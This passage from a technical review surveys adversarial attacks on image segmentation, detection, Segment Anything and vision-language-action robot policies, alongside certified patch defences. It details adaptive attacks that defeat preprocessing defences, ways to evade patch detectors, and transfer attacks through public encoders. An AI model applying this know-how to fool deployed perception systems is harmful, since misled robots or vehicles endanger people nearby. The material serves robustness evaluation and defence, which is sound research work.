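Noise made at half resolution barely affected the network at full resolution. The iterated attack was stronger than FGSM at the scale it was made for, but it lost more of its effect at other scales. Iterated attacks had also survived printing less well than FGSM. Arnab and colleagues connect this sensitivity to scale with the printed stop signs of Lu and colleagues, where noise could work at one distance and fail at another.

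The protection largely disappears when the attacker includes all the scales. Noise made on the three scales together damaged the full-size network almost as much as noise made for that network alone. The multiscale network's advantage also shrank under the stronger, iterated attack. Under FGSM, its IoU ratio was 53.1%, compared with 37.7% for the full-size network. Under the iterated attack, the ratios were 21.5% and 15.5%.

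### An adaptive attack on JPEG compression

If a change of scale can disrupt adversarial noise, other changes to the image might too. Arnab and colleagues tried four before passing the image to DeepLab v2: JPEG compression at a random quality, a random amount of blur, random shifts in colour, and conversion to greyscale with random weights for the three colour channels. None changed the score on clean images by more than about two points.

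When the adversarial noise was first generated on the plain network and the transformation was applied afterward, JPEG compression seemed to work very well, raising the IoU under attack from 15.5% to 47.7%.

This test assumes that the attacker does not know about the compression. An adaptive attack drops that assumption. Arnab and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Their adaptive attack changes how each step is computed:

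1. Make ten copies of the current image and apply a different random transformation to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each copy.
3. Average the ten gradients and take the usual sign step.

This method also uses expectation over transformation, but with compression instead of camera angles. JPEG adds a difficulty because it rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient. The researchers ran the real compression when computing the network's output, but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient.

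The table gives the IoU on Pascal VOC with a budget of 8. The last column gives the lowest score under any of five attacks, one made for each transformation and one made for no transformation.

| Transformation used as a defence | Attack that ignores it | Attack that averages over it | Strongest of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% | 17.2% |
| Blur | 43.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
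| Colour shifts | 33.5% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Greyscale | 25.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| None | 15.5% | | 11.6% |

Most of the protection appeared only because the tests used the wrong attack. With the right one, JPEG's gain fell from 32 points to about 4, and colour shifts and greyscale gave essentially none.

Even the adaptive attack did not find the worst case. Noise made for colour shifts damaged the JPEG-protected network more (17.2%) than noise made for JPEG did (19.7%). On the undefended network, noise made for JPEG was stronger than the standard attack, so the original figure of 15.5% was also too high.

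Keeping the transformation secret might still help a defender somewhat. Noise made for JPEG left the score at 50.0% when the system converted the image to greyscale instead. But noise made for greyscale kept the score between 13.6% and 22.4% under all four transformations, so an attacker may not need to guess which one the system uses.

### Confidence that looks like robustness

CRF-RNN, another of the eight networks, appeared robust for a different reason. It is FCN8s with an added conditional random field (CRF), a final stage that encourages nearby pixels of similar colour to share a label. It did noticeably better than FCN8s under untargeted attacks. Stronger smoothing did not improve robustness, which suggests that the CRF was not simply filtering out the noise.

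The CRF makes the network very confident. The average confidence was 99.1% with the CRF and 95.2% without it. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the loss is close to zero and its gradient gives the attacker little useful information, an effect called gradient masking. The network still has weak points, but the attack cannot find them by following the gradient.

Arnab and colleagues got around the CRF in two ways. First, they made FGSM noise on plain FCN8s and added it to CRF-RNN's input, where it did more damage than noise made on CRF-RNN itself. When transferred noise does more damage than a white-box attack, the white-box attack is not making full use of its access to the network. Second, they targeted the least likely class, for which the loss is large, and found hardly any difference between the two networks.

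### More steps and better losses

Ten attack steps are enough to break many classifiers but not to measure the robustness of a segmentation network. *SegPGD* showed this in 2022 on adversarially trained networks, which had already seen attacked images. One was trained with DDC-AT, a method by Xu and colleagues and the first of its kind that researchers had studied in depth for segmentation. The table shows the mIoU of PSPNet on Cityscapes with a budget of 8, as the number of PGD steps in the test increases.

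| Training | No attack | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| DDC-AT | 71.9% | 24.4% | 20.9% | 17.9% | 13.0% |
| Adversarial, 3-step PGD | 71.3% | 28.8% | 17.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Adversarial, 3-step SegPGD | 71.0% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 19.2% | 13.0% |
| Adversarial, 7-step PGD | 69.9% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 23.9% | 22.8% |
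| Adversarial, 7-step SegPGD | 70.2% | 27.1% | 25.6% | 24.3% | 23.1% |

The network trained with 3-step PGD fell from 28.8% to 4.0% when only the length of the attack changed. The networks' ranking also changed. At ten attack steps, 3-step SegPGD training looks best by a wide margin, but at a hundred it is ten points behind both 7-step methods.

Running PGD for longer is expensive, so researchers looked for losses that use each step better. Ordinary cross-entropy spends most of its gradient on pixels that the attack has already fooled. The SegPGD attack gives the loss of correctly labelled pixels a weight of 1 − λ and the loss of mislabelled pixels a weight of λ, where

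λ = (t − 1) / 2T at step t of T.

At the first step λ is 0, and the attack targets only pixels that the network still classifies correctly. By the last step λ is close to 0.5, and correctly and incorrectly classified pixels count almost equally, which stops pixels that were fooled earlier from reverting to their correct labels.

With this rule, a pixel's weight jumps the moment its label flips. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces the jump with a smooth change. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. Probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) give a weight of 0.74. If the next step changes them to (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), the label flips, but the weight only falls to 0.67. At (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), where the network is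 confidently wrong, the weight is 0.12.

On an undefended DeepLabV3 with a budget of 8, PGD lowered the mIoU on Pascal VOC to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. CosPGD also needed fewer steps to rank networks correctly. SegPGD made PSPNet look more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps, but less robust after five. CosPGD already showed PSPNet to be less robust after three.

### Combining attacks

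Croce and colleagues, by contrast, found CosPGD slightly to substantially weaker than SegPGD in nearly all of their tests, with 300 iterations for each attack. The two studies used different networks and budgets, so both may be right, in which case no single loss is a safe choice.

Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) therefore runs three attacks on every image. The first uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Its gradient approaches zero as the probability of the correct label does, so badly mislabelled pixels have little effect on the attack. The second uses cross-entropy and leaves out the mislabelled pixels. The third does the same but divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that a rare class such as bicycle counts as much as road.

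The division by class size is aimed at mIoU, which cannot be attacked image by image because it depends on the whole test set. Let TP be the number of pixels correctly labelled as some class, FP the number wrongly given that label and FN the number of the class's pixels that the network missed. Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN).

The right-hand side is the share of the class's pixels that the network labels correctly. An attack that lowers this share for every class also lowers mIoU, and can work on one image at a time.

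SEA also changes the search, because attacks restricted to the allowed budget sometimes got stuck when a larger one would have led them further. Each attack runs for 90 iterations with twice the allowed budget, then 90 with one and a half times that budget, and finally 120 with the allowed budget itself. At each reduction, SEA pulls the result back within the smaller budget.

The table shows the mIoU remaining on Pascal VOC after each method. UPerNet is a segmentation network, built here on the convolutional classifier ConvNeXt. Croce and colleagues made the adversarially trained version themselves.

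| Network | Budget | No attack | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, standard training | 0.5 | 77.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 8.6% |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 2 | 76.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| UPerNet, adversarially trained | 4 | 75.9% | 65.6% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| UPerNet, adversarially trained | 8 | 75.9% | 47.3% | 41.4% | 34.6% |
| UPerNet, adversarially trained | 12 | 75.9% | 26.4% | 15.8% | 5.5% |

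The DDC-AT network kept 24% on Cityscapes under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8, but fell to 0% on Pascal VOC with a budget of 2. For the network that has some robustness, all the attack methods give similar results at a budget of 4, but the results diverge as the budget grows. At a budget of 12, testing with CosPGD would have overstated this network's mIoU almost fivefold.

SEA lacks a black-box attack. AutoAttack, the standard test suite for image classifiers, includes one, which can expose gradient masking because it does not use gradients. Croce and colleagues had no efficient equivalent for segmentation, and they warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of defences that mask gradients.

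Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, had concluded that DDC-AT was such a defence. Attacks on only the network's final output missed much of its weakness. Attacks were more successful when they also pushed the features that the backbone passes to the rest of the network in a random direction.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) extended an earlier test to 22 adversarially trained models and ten attacks, including SEA's and two versions of DAG, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation: Trying Harder Pays Off*. They ran every attack on every image and kept the most damaging result for each image. On a DDC-AT version of DeepLabV3, DAG with small steps lowered the average mIoU per Cityscapes image only from 49.6% to 45.3%, while taking the worst result from all ten attacks lowered it to 0.02%. Among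 single attacks, one on the cosine similarity of the logits did best against undefended networks, while SEA's losses often did best against the more robust ones.

### Why early adversarial training failed

Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct labels and δ for a perturbation within the budget. The inner maximum is an attack, and the engineers rerun it for each batch of images because the weights keep changing. An attack with k steps makes training about k + 1 times as expensive. A segmentation network can take a hundred steps to fool properly, so the early methods trained on much weaker attacks than the ones that later broke them.

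They also used half clean and half adversarial images in each batch, which Halmosi and colleagues compared with fully adversarial batches. The table gives the mIoU of PSPNet. The scores under attack combine all ten attacks, with a budget of 8.

| Training | Pascal VOC, clean | Pascal VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.9% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 0.0% |
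| DDC-AT, half adversarial | 67.5% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 0.0% |
| PGD, half adversarial | 66.7% | 0.1% | 61.9% | 0.0% |
| SegPGD, half adversarial | 51.6% | 0.0% | 59.7% | 0.0% |
| PGD, fully adversarial | 24.3% | 5.4% | 32.7% | 16.4% |
| SegPGD, fully adversarial | 23.3% | 5.9% | 31.2% | 20.3% |

Under attack, every network trained on half-adversarial batches failed completely. Those trained only on adversarial images kept some accuracy under attack but lost half or more of their accuracy on clean images. Halmosi and colleagues had been suspicious of the earlier claims because making an image classifier robust usually lowers its accuracy, yet the supposedly robust segmentation networks had lost almost none.

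The mixture of images cannot be the whole explanation, because Croce and colleagues also used fully adversarial batches, and one of their networks still had no robustness after training for 50 passes through the data with a two-step attack.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Engineers normally start training a segmentation network from a classifier already trained on ImageNet, whose features are easy to fool. Croce and colleagues instead started from an adversarially trained classifier and continued with adversarial training for segmentation. They compared this with starting from an ordinary ImageNet classifier for UPerNet on Pascal VOC, using a training budget of 4 and testing with SEA.

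| Backbone at the start | Attack steps in training | Passes through the data | Clean pixel accuracy | Clean mIoU | Pixel accuracy, budget 4 | mIoU, budget 4 | mIoU, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 77.4% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% | 76.3% | 86.5% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 73.1% | 86.7% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
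| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 75.2% | 88.6% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 75.5% | 88.6% | 64.8% | 35.1% |

With two attack steps and 50 passes over the training data, the network became robust only if it started from a robust backbone. An ordinary backbone caught up after six times as much training, so the main benefit of a robust one is saving computing time. This saving is easy to obtain because robust ImageNet classifiers are already available to download in many sizes.

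Clean accuracy drops by about two points of mIoU on Pascal VOC, far less than Halmosi and colleagues measured for their PSPNets. The smaller training budget, the newer architecture and the robust backbone probably all contribute. On ADE20K, which is harder with its 150 classes, the same method gave a clean mIoU of 31.7% and an attacked mIoU of 17.2% at a budget of 4, compared with 26.1% and 12.8% from an ordinary backbone.

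More recent work has tried to improve the attacks used in training. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with the pixels about which the network is least confident and spreads the perturbation to more confident ones. The paper reports that training with this attack produces more robust networks than training with existing attacks. Croce and colleagues, by contrast, gained nothing from training with their own stronger losses and kept ordinary cross-entropy. The Jensen-Shannon loss gives almost no weight to badly misclassified pixels, which is useful in an attack but makes it poorly suited to training a network to correct them.

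### Large objects survive and small ones disappear

Croce and colleagues' networks were the most robust that Halmosi and colleagues tested, but they have a weakness that doesn't show in the standard score, intersection over union (IoU). This score pools each class's pixels over the whole test set before dividing, so large objects count for more than small ones. Suppose a network finds 9,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel bird in one image and completely misses a 100-pixel bird in another. If there are no false alarms, the standard IoU for birds is 9,000/10,100, or 89%, while the average of the two images' scores is 45%.

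On the smaller of Croce and colleagues' two networks, the ten attacks lowered the usual mIoU from 72.1% to 32.8% and the average over images from 74.1% to 13.2%. In the example images, the attacks removed small birds entirely from the segmentation but left much of a large one. Halmosi and colleagues infer that the network learned to be robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. On a road, an object that appears small may well be a pedestrian still far enough away for the car to brake.

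Pixel accuracy can mislead even more. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set, so a program that labels everything as background would score 74% under any attack. A PSPNet trained only on SegPGD examples had a pixel accuracy of 46.2% under attack, but this fell to 9.1% when Halmosi and colleagues excluded the background.

### Benchmarks since 2025

Image classification has had a public leaderboard, RobustBench, since 2020. For segmentation, the largest comparison is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* from 2025, which covers 76 segmentation models on four datasets. It attacks each model with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD and reports the lowest mIoU.

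With a budget of 8, almost all the models failed completely, so the benchmark could not rank them. When attacks were limited by L2 norm instead, the more accurate models also tended to be more robust. A model's size mattered less than its design. Mask2Former has far fewer parameters than InternImage, one of the largest models tested, but was more robust to both kinds of attack. This agrees with what Arnab and colleagues found for E-Net eight years earlier. Clean accuracy has risen steadily over the years, but robustness has not kept pace.

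The benchmark uses only 20 steps per attack, on the grounds that this is enough to compare models, but the PSPNet results on Cityscapes are a counterexample. Training with 3-step SegPGD was slightly ahead of training with 7-step PGD at 20 attack steps, but almost five points behind at 40. The benchmark's finding that ordinary models fail still holds, because stronger attacks could only lower their scores further.

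### Promptable segmenters

The Segment Anything models, which outline whatever a user points at or names, have followed the same pattern of seeming robust until better attacks appeared. According to *Vanish into Thin Air*, Attack-SAM was the first attack to use PGD against the original model, and it needed new noise for each image and prompt. DarkSAM later fooled the model with a single noise pattern for all images.

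When Wang and colleagues adapted DarkSAM to SAM3, it had no effect on average precision, which was 59.5% with the noise and 59.4% without it. Testing with DarkSAM alone would therefore have made SAM3 look robust. Their own attack, designed around SAM3's scoring, was weak with a noise budget of 4, broke the model with 8, and was stronger still with 16. The same noise also worked on the updated SAM3.1. They tried combining the results of several prompts, retraining a small part of the model, and smoothing the output over video frames, but none of these simple defences recovered much of the lost performance.

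Zhou and colleagues designed their attack to work even when the prompt changes. For each training image, they reworded phrases, shifted points and enlarged boxes, then optimised the noise against whichever version the model recognised most confidently. This applies the adaptive principle to the user's behaviour, since users could otherwise easily get around the noise by rephrasing a request. With text prompts on video, the attack cut mIoU from 68.5% to 0.0% for SAM3, from 68.7% to 1.3% for SAM3.1, and from 73.5% to 12.5% for a variant called E-SAM3.

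These attacks require the model's weights, which Meta publishes. Publishing them also exposes other systems, because many developers build specialised models on Segment Anything's image encoder. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) made adversarial examples using the public encoder and a small amount of reference data. These examples fooled models adapted from that encoder for different tasks. An attacker may therefore have white-box access to the largest part of a robot's vision system without seeing the robot's own software.

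## Detecting, masking and certifying against patches

Because a patch is confined to one area of the image, a defender can look for that area or cover it up. Neither would work against faint noise spread over every pixel.

Some patch defences detect attacks, raising an alarm when an image contains one. Others recover the output that the model would have given without the patch. Either kind can come with a certificate, which is a proof that no patch up to a stated size can defeat the defence on a given image, whatever the patch's pattern or position. Researchers call defences without a certificate empirical, and their reported success holds only for the attacks tested.

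### Unusual features inside the network

Nakka and Salzmann built a detector for their own attacks on segmentation networks, which change the labels of pixels far from the patch. At each layer of the network, they computed the average feature vector of every class on training images, and the spread around these averages. For a new image, they measured how far the features at each position lay from the nearest class average, relative to that spread (the Mahalanobis distance). A small classifier, trained on examples of attacks, then combined the distances from all the layers. It can judge the whole image or each pixel separately. The pixel version is meant to find the pixels whose labels the attack has changed, not the patch itself.

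They evaluated the detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attacked image as more likely to be attacked than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table covers the universal patch at the centre of the image and the noise confined to the most sensitive blocks.

| Network | Universal patch: images | Universal patch: pixels | Sensitive blocks: images | Sensitive blocks: pixels |
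|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| PSPNet | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PSANet | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DANet | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Two older detectors, designed for whole-image noise, did much worse on the sensitive blocks. One checks whether overlapping crops get consistent labels, and its AUROC fell from at least 0.89 on whole-image noise to between 0.50 and 0.59. The other generates a picture from the predicted label map and compares it with the input, and its AUROC fell from 1.00 to between 0.65 and 0.82. A local attack leaves most of the label map intact, so both checks have little to detect.

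None of these attacks was designed to evade the new detector. An attacker who knew about it could add a penalty that keeps the features close to a class average, but Nakka and Salzmann did not test such an attack.

Rossolini and colleagues did test their detector against an informed attacker. It relies on the unusually strong activations that patches tend to cause inside a network, and it is simple enough to run in real time:

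1. Take the features from the first layer where the network's parallel paths merge.
2. At each position, keep only the largest absolute value.
3. Normalise these values using the mean and spread from 1,000 clean images.
4. Add up the values that exceed the 99.9th percentile for clean images.
5. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

On the Cityscapes validation images, the totals for BiSeNet perfectly separated clean images from patched ones. The detector added very little to the network's running time, whereas HyperNeuron, the earlier method it builds on, added 20% to 50%.

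For the informed attack, the researchers trained patches to cause errors while keeping activations low, and varied the weight on each aim. Patches trained mostly to keep activations low escaped detection but did little more damage than random ones. With one fixed threshold, the detector raised no false alarms and caught only the patches trained with at least 80% of the weight on causing errors, which were also the most harmful. This suggests that a patch needs strong activations to do much damage. But the attack penalised all activations at that layer, while the detector counts only the extreme ones, so a penalty aimed at those might preserve more of the patch's strength.

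The printed poster was harder to detect because printing weakened the activations as well as the attack. The researchers lowered the threshold until the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean calibration images. It then detected the poster in two late frames, when the car was close, but missed an earlier frame in which the poster had visibly changed several areas. At 20 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every five seconds on average.

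### Finding the patch and painting over it

Many defences for object detectors go further and try to remove the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine empirical defences against patches that hide people. The researchers trained the patches using 13 attack methods, with full access to 11 detectors. Without a defence, average precision for people was 30.7%. NutNet raised it the most, to 76.5%, followed by PAD at 76.1% and NAPGuard at 75.9%. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving robot.

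NAPGuard located patches most accurately, while NutNet was only average at this. A defence can restore the right output without outlining the patch exactly, but it can also find the patch and still fail if it removes something important as well. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD did worse than many of the other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them along with the attack.

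Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog, were harder to remove. Under one such attack, GNAP, average precision was 73.5% with or without a defence called SAC. But GNAP was also a weak attack, since patches from a less natural-looking method had lowered average precision to 33.9%. Making a patch blend in seems to remove much of its strength.

Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass many of these methods. SAC was easy to defeat, but PAD resisted the attacks well. They attribute this to PAD's use of the large Segment Anything model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. That is a weak reason for confidence, since gradient masking had also made CRF-RNN look robust. There is better reason to trust Zmask and Jedi, which look for properties that patches seem to need, namely strong activations and a high density of detail, so a patch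 that avoids these properties loses strength. This agrees with Rossolini and colleagues' findings.

### Two rounds of masks

With a certificate, defenders don't need to guess what the next attack will look like. Early certified defences used classifiers with small receptive fields so that a patch could corrupt only a few features, but this made the classifiers much less accurate. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead masks parts of the image, which works with any classifier.

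A small example of the method uses an image of a dog, six pixels in a row, and a patch two pixels wide. The defender prepares three masks: A covers pixels 1 to 3, B covers 3 to 5, and C covers 4 to 6. Wherever the patch goes, at least one mask covers it completely.

Suppose the attacker puts the patch on pixels 5 and 6, which only C fully covers. In the first round, the defender classifies the image under each mask separately. The results might be cat under A, cat under B and dog under C. A majority vote would wrongly return cat, so the defender tests the minority label in a second round. With C in place, the defender adds each mask in turn. The patch stays hidden, and the classifier returns dog every time. Because the second round is unanimous, the defence returns dog.

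A better-designed patch might produce the label dog under mask A, cat under B and dog under C. Cat is the minority label, so the defender checks it by adding each mask to B. Adding C covers the patch and changes the label to dog. Because the second-round labels are not unanimous, the defender rejects cat and returns the majority label, dog.

The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly, when clean, under every possible pair of masks, including the same mask twice. Once a mask covers the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under that mask. The defence can return a label in three ways, and none of them can give a wrong one:

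- If all the first-round labels agree, the shared label is correct, because the mask that covers the patch produces the correct label.
- If a minority label passes the second round, it is correct, because one of the second masks covers the patch and would have exposed a wrong label.
- If no minority label passes, the majority label is correct. Otherwise, the correct label from the covering mask would have been in the minority, and it would have passed the second round.

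The proof does not depend on the patch's pattern, so it holds even if the attacker knows the defence and the classifier completely. The share of test images that meet the mask condition is a lower bound on robustness, unlike a score measured under attack.

Xiang and colleagues tested a defence on ImageNet using 36 masks and a vision transformer. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the image, placed anywhere. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. The best earlier method had a certified accuracy of 26.0% and a clean accuracy of 54.6%.

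Detection is easier to certify than recovery. Minority Reports, an earlier defence, uses a single round of masks and raises an alarm when the labels disagree. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% for the same patch size. But an attacker can keep the alarm on permanently, which may be enough to stop a machine that has no human to take over.

### Patch size, number and time

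The proof fails if the patch covers more of the image than the defender assumed, which is a practical problem for a moving camera. The two-metre roadside poster, for example, would exceed 2% of the image once the car came within about 7 metres.

Certified accuracy falls if the defender assumes a larger patch. It fell to 46.1% for a square patch covering 8% of the image and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter of the image, though clean accuracy stayed above 80% even at the larger size. Certified accuracy is also lower when the defense must cover more patches or a wider range of shapes. On 500 test images, it was 63.2% for one square patch covering 2% of the image but 45.8% for two covering 1% each. For a single patch covering 1%, it was 68.2% if the patch had to be square and 49.8% if it could be any rectangle.

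The most accurate version of PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image. A faster version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. Neither version could keep up with a camera recording 20 frames per second. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked images in parallel on several processors, or defending only some frames, which leaves the others without a guarantee.

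Later work has tried to relax these limits. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification so that it grows linearly with the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser has to check every pair of masks. *CertMask* leaves video and unknown patch sizes to future work. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) criticises PatchCleanser for needing to know the patch size and proposes a defence intended to work without it.

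For object detectors, Zheng and colleagues compared empirical defences with two certified ones, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Against one known single-patch attack on YOLOv3, the certified defences reached an average precision of about 69%, while the empirical defences NutNet and PAD reached about 87%. The test shows how much precision a user may give up for a certified guarantee, but it does not measure the protection against untried attacks that the guarantee is meant to provide. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

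### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean image whose correct label is known. An image from a camera in use may already contain a patch, and its correct label is unknown. The defender could use the classifier's output on the unmasked image in place of the correct label, and issue a certificate if the classifier gives that same label under every pair of masks.

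Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that this fails whenever a patch changes the label of a certified image. For example, if a patch makes the classifier label a dog as a cat, it returns cat without a mask but dog under the mask that covers the patch. Because the labels disagree, the defence cannot issue a certificate. It may still recover the right label, but the user has no proof that it is right.

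The MRCert defence applies up to four masks at once and treats images differently depending on whether they appear to contain no patch, one patch or more. On ImageNet images attacked with patches 16 pixels wide (about 0.5% of the image), it returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images that had fooled the classifier. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. With patches 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the image), MRCert's rate was 24.8%.

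The trade-off is that MRCert certifies fewer clean images. With the larger patch size, it certified the correct label for 39.5% of them, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE, although the two had almost the same clean accuracy. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. The certificate assumes that the image contains at most one patch of the stated size. It guarantees only the label that the clean image would have received, so the defence can certify a wrong label if the classifier would have been wrong without an attack.

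### A guarantee for every pixel

An image classifier can often recognise a dog when a mask covers part of its body, but a semantic segmentation network also has to label the pixels under the mask. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) address this in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* by filling the masked regions with an inpainting model, which completes an image from its visible parts. An ordinary segmentation network then labels the completed image. The researchers call the method demasked smoothing and describe it as the first certified defence against patches for segmentation.

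For recovery, the method divides the image into vertical strips as wide as the largest expected patch and makes five versions of it. Each strip is visible in only one version, so each version shows about a fifth of the original, and the inpainting model fills in the rest. The network labels all five versions, and each pixel gets the label with the most votes.

The guarantee follows from counting votes. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, so it can affect at most two of the five versions. If all five agree on a pixel's label when the image is clean, at least three votes stay the same under attack, and the label cannot change. Two patches could affect four versions, so the argument would not hold.

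For detection, each mask hides only one vertical strip, and the strips overlap so that any patch falls completely within at least one of them. The user gets the network's normal output and a map of the pixels where the normal and masked results all agree. A pixel is certified if the results agree on it in the clean image. An attacker cannot change a certified pixel's label without causing a disagreement, because at least one masked result is computed without the patch.

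The table gives results on ADE20K for BEiT-B, a transformer-based network. Certified recall is the share of a class's pixels that are both correctly labelled and certified. Large classes, such as road and sky, are those that cover, on average, more than a fifth of the area of an image in which they appear.

| Measure | Detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU without the defence | 53.1% | 53.1% |
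| mIoU with the defence, no attack | 53.1% | 24.9% |
| Pixels both correct and certified | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| Certified recall, large classes | 57.3% | 41.3% |
| Certified recall, all classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| False alerts on correct pixels, no attack | 20.0% | Not applicable |

Recovery lowers the network's mIoU by more than half even when nobody attacks. Detection leaves the output unchanged but raises a false alert for one correctly labelled pixel in five. Yatsura and colleagues could not give a useful guarantee for mIoU, because uncertified pixels might receive any label under attack and there is no useful limit on how many would be wrongly labelled as, say, a car.

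The gap between large classes and all classes matters most for safety. Some of it is unavoidable, since a patch can cover a small object completely and leave nothing to recover. But the recovery masks can also hide small objects when there is no patch. On a street image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, a square patch covering 0.5% of the image would be about 102 pixels wide, and so would each strip. A distant pedestrian who fits within one strip is visible in only one of the five versions. The inpainting model is unlikely to add a person to the other four, so the vote will probably remove the pedestrian.

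The method is also far too slow for live camera video. With five data-centre GPUs working in parallel, the 2,000 ADE20K validation images took about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection, or roughly 2 and 4 seconds per image.

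## What carries over to robots that act on camera images

Most of the attacks described so far end with a wrong label or a missing box. An attack on a robot has to end with a wrong movement. Anyone who cites the older attacks as evidence that robots are vulnerable relies on five premises:

1. The robot's actions depend on a learned image encoder, the part of a network that turns pixels into features.
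2. A small or local change to the image can move those features a long way.
3. An attacker can place such a change in the scene, and it keeps working as the robot and its cameras move.
4. The error reaches the robot's actions, and later camera frames do not correct it.
5. Safeguards do not stop it.

Research on classifiers, detectors and segmentation networks gives strong evidence that changing a small part of an image can change a network's features. There is mixed evidence that printed patterns still work when the camera moves, and little evidence that these attacks change a robot's actions. Since 2024, researchers have attacked robot policies directly, which makes it possible to test each of these claims.

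### How a camera image becomes a movement

A policy is a function that turns observations into actions. Researchers first attacked neural policies in this way on video games. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) applied FGSM to networks that had learned four Atari games from screen images by trial and error. In many cases, perturbations with a budget of 0.001 cut the network's score by half or more. That budget is about a quarter of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, so rounding would erase the perturbation in an ordinary image file. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) also found that very small perturbations easily fooled a network that played Pong. A policy can therefore have the same weakness as the image network inside it, but in a game, no printer, lens or lighting alters the perturbation before it reaches the network.

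Vision-language-action models (VLAs) control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the usual design. A visual encoder turns each small square of the image into a vector, and a language encoder turns each piece of the instruction into a vector. A large vision-language network combines the two sets and computes the action:

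A = f(Eᵥ(v), Eₜ(t)),

where v is the image, t is the instruction, Eᵥ and Eₜ are the encoders and A is the action. For a robot arm, A usually consists of seven numbers that control the hand's movement, its rotation and the gripper. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA that most of the attack studies use, receives one image of 224 by 224 pixels and produces these numbers one after another, as a language model produces words. OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved fine-tuning, also uses a camera on the robot's wrist and predicts eight steps at a time. π0, which comes from a different family of models, generates continuous movements.

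An attacker who wants a believable segmentation has to control most of the network's half a million output labels, while one who only wants a robot's task to fail can push a VLA's seven output numbers in almost any wrong direction. But a VLA receives inputs that a patch doesn't change, such as the instruction and, in many models, the robot's joint positions. It also works in a closed loop, where each movement changes what the camera sees next, so the robot has a chance to respond to its own mistakes.

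The robot's dependence on the camera image is easy to confirm. Xu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). When they covered 5% of the image with a square of random noise, the average success rate fell from 74.7% to 53.3%. An attack therefore has to do considerably more damage than random noise to show that its design matters.

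### Patches that disrupt the encoder

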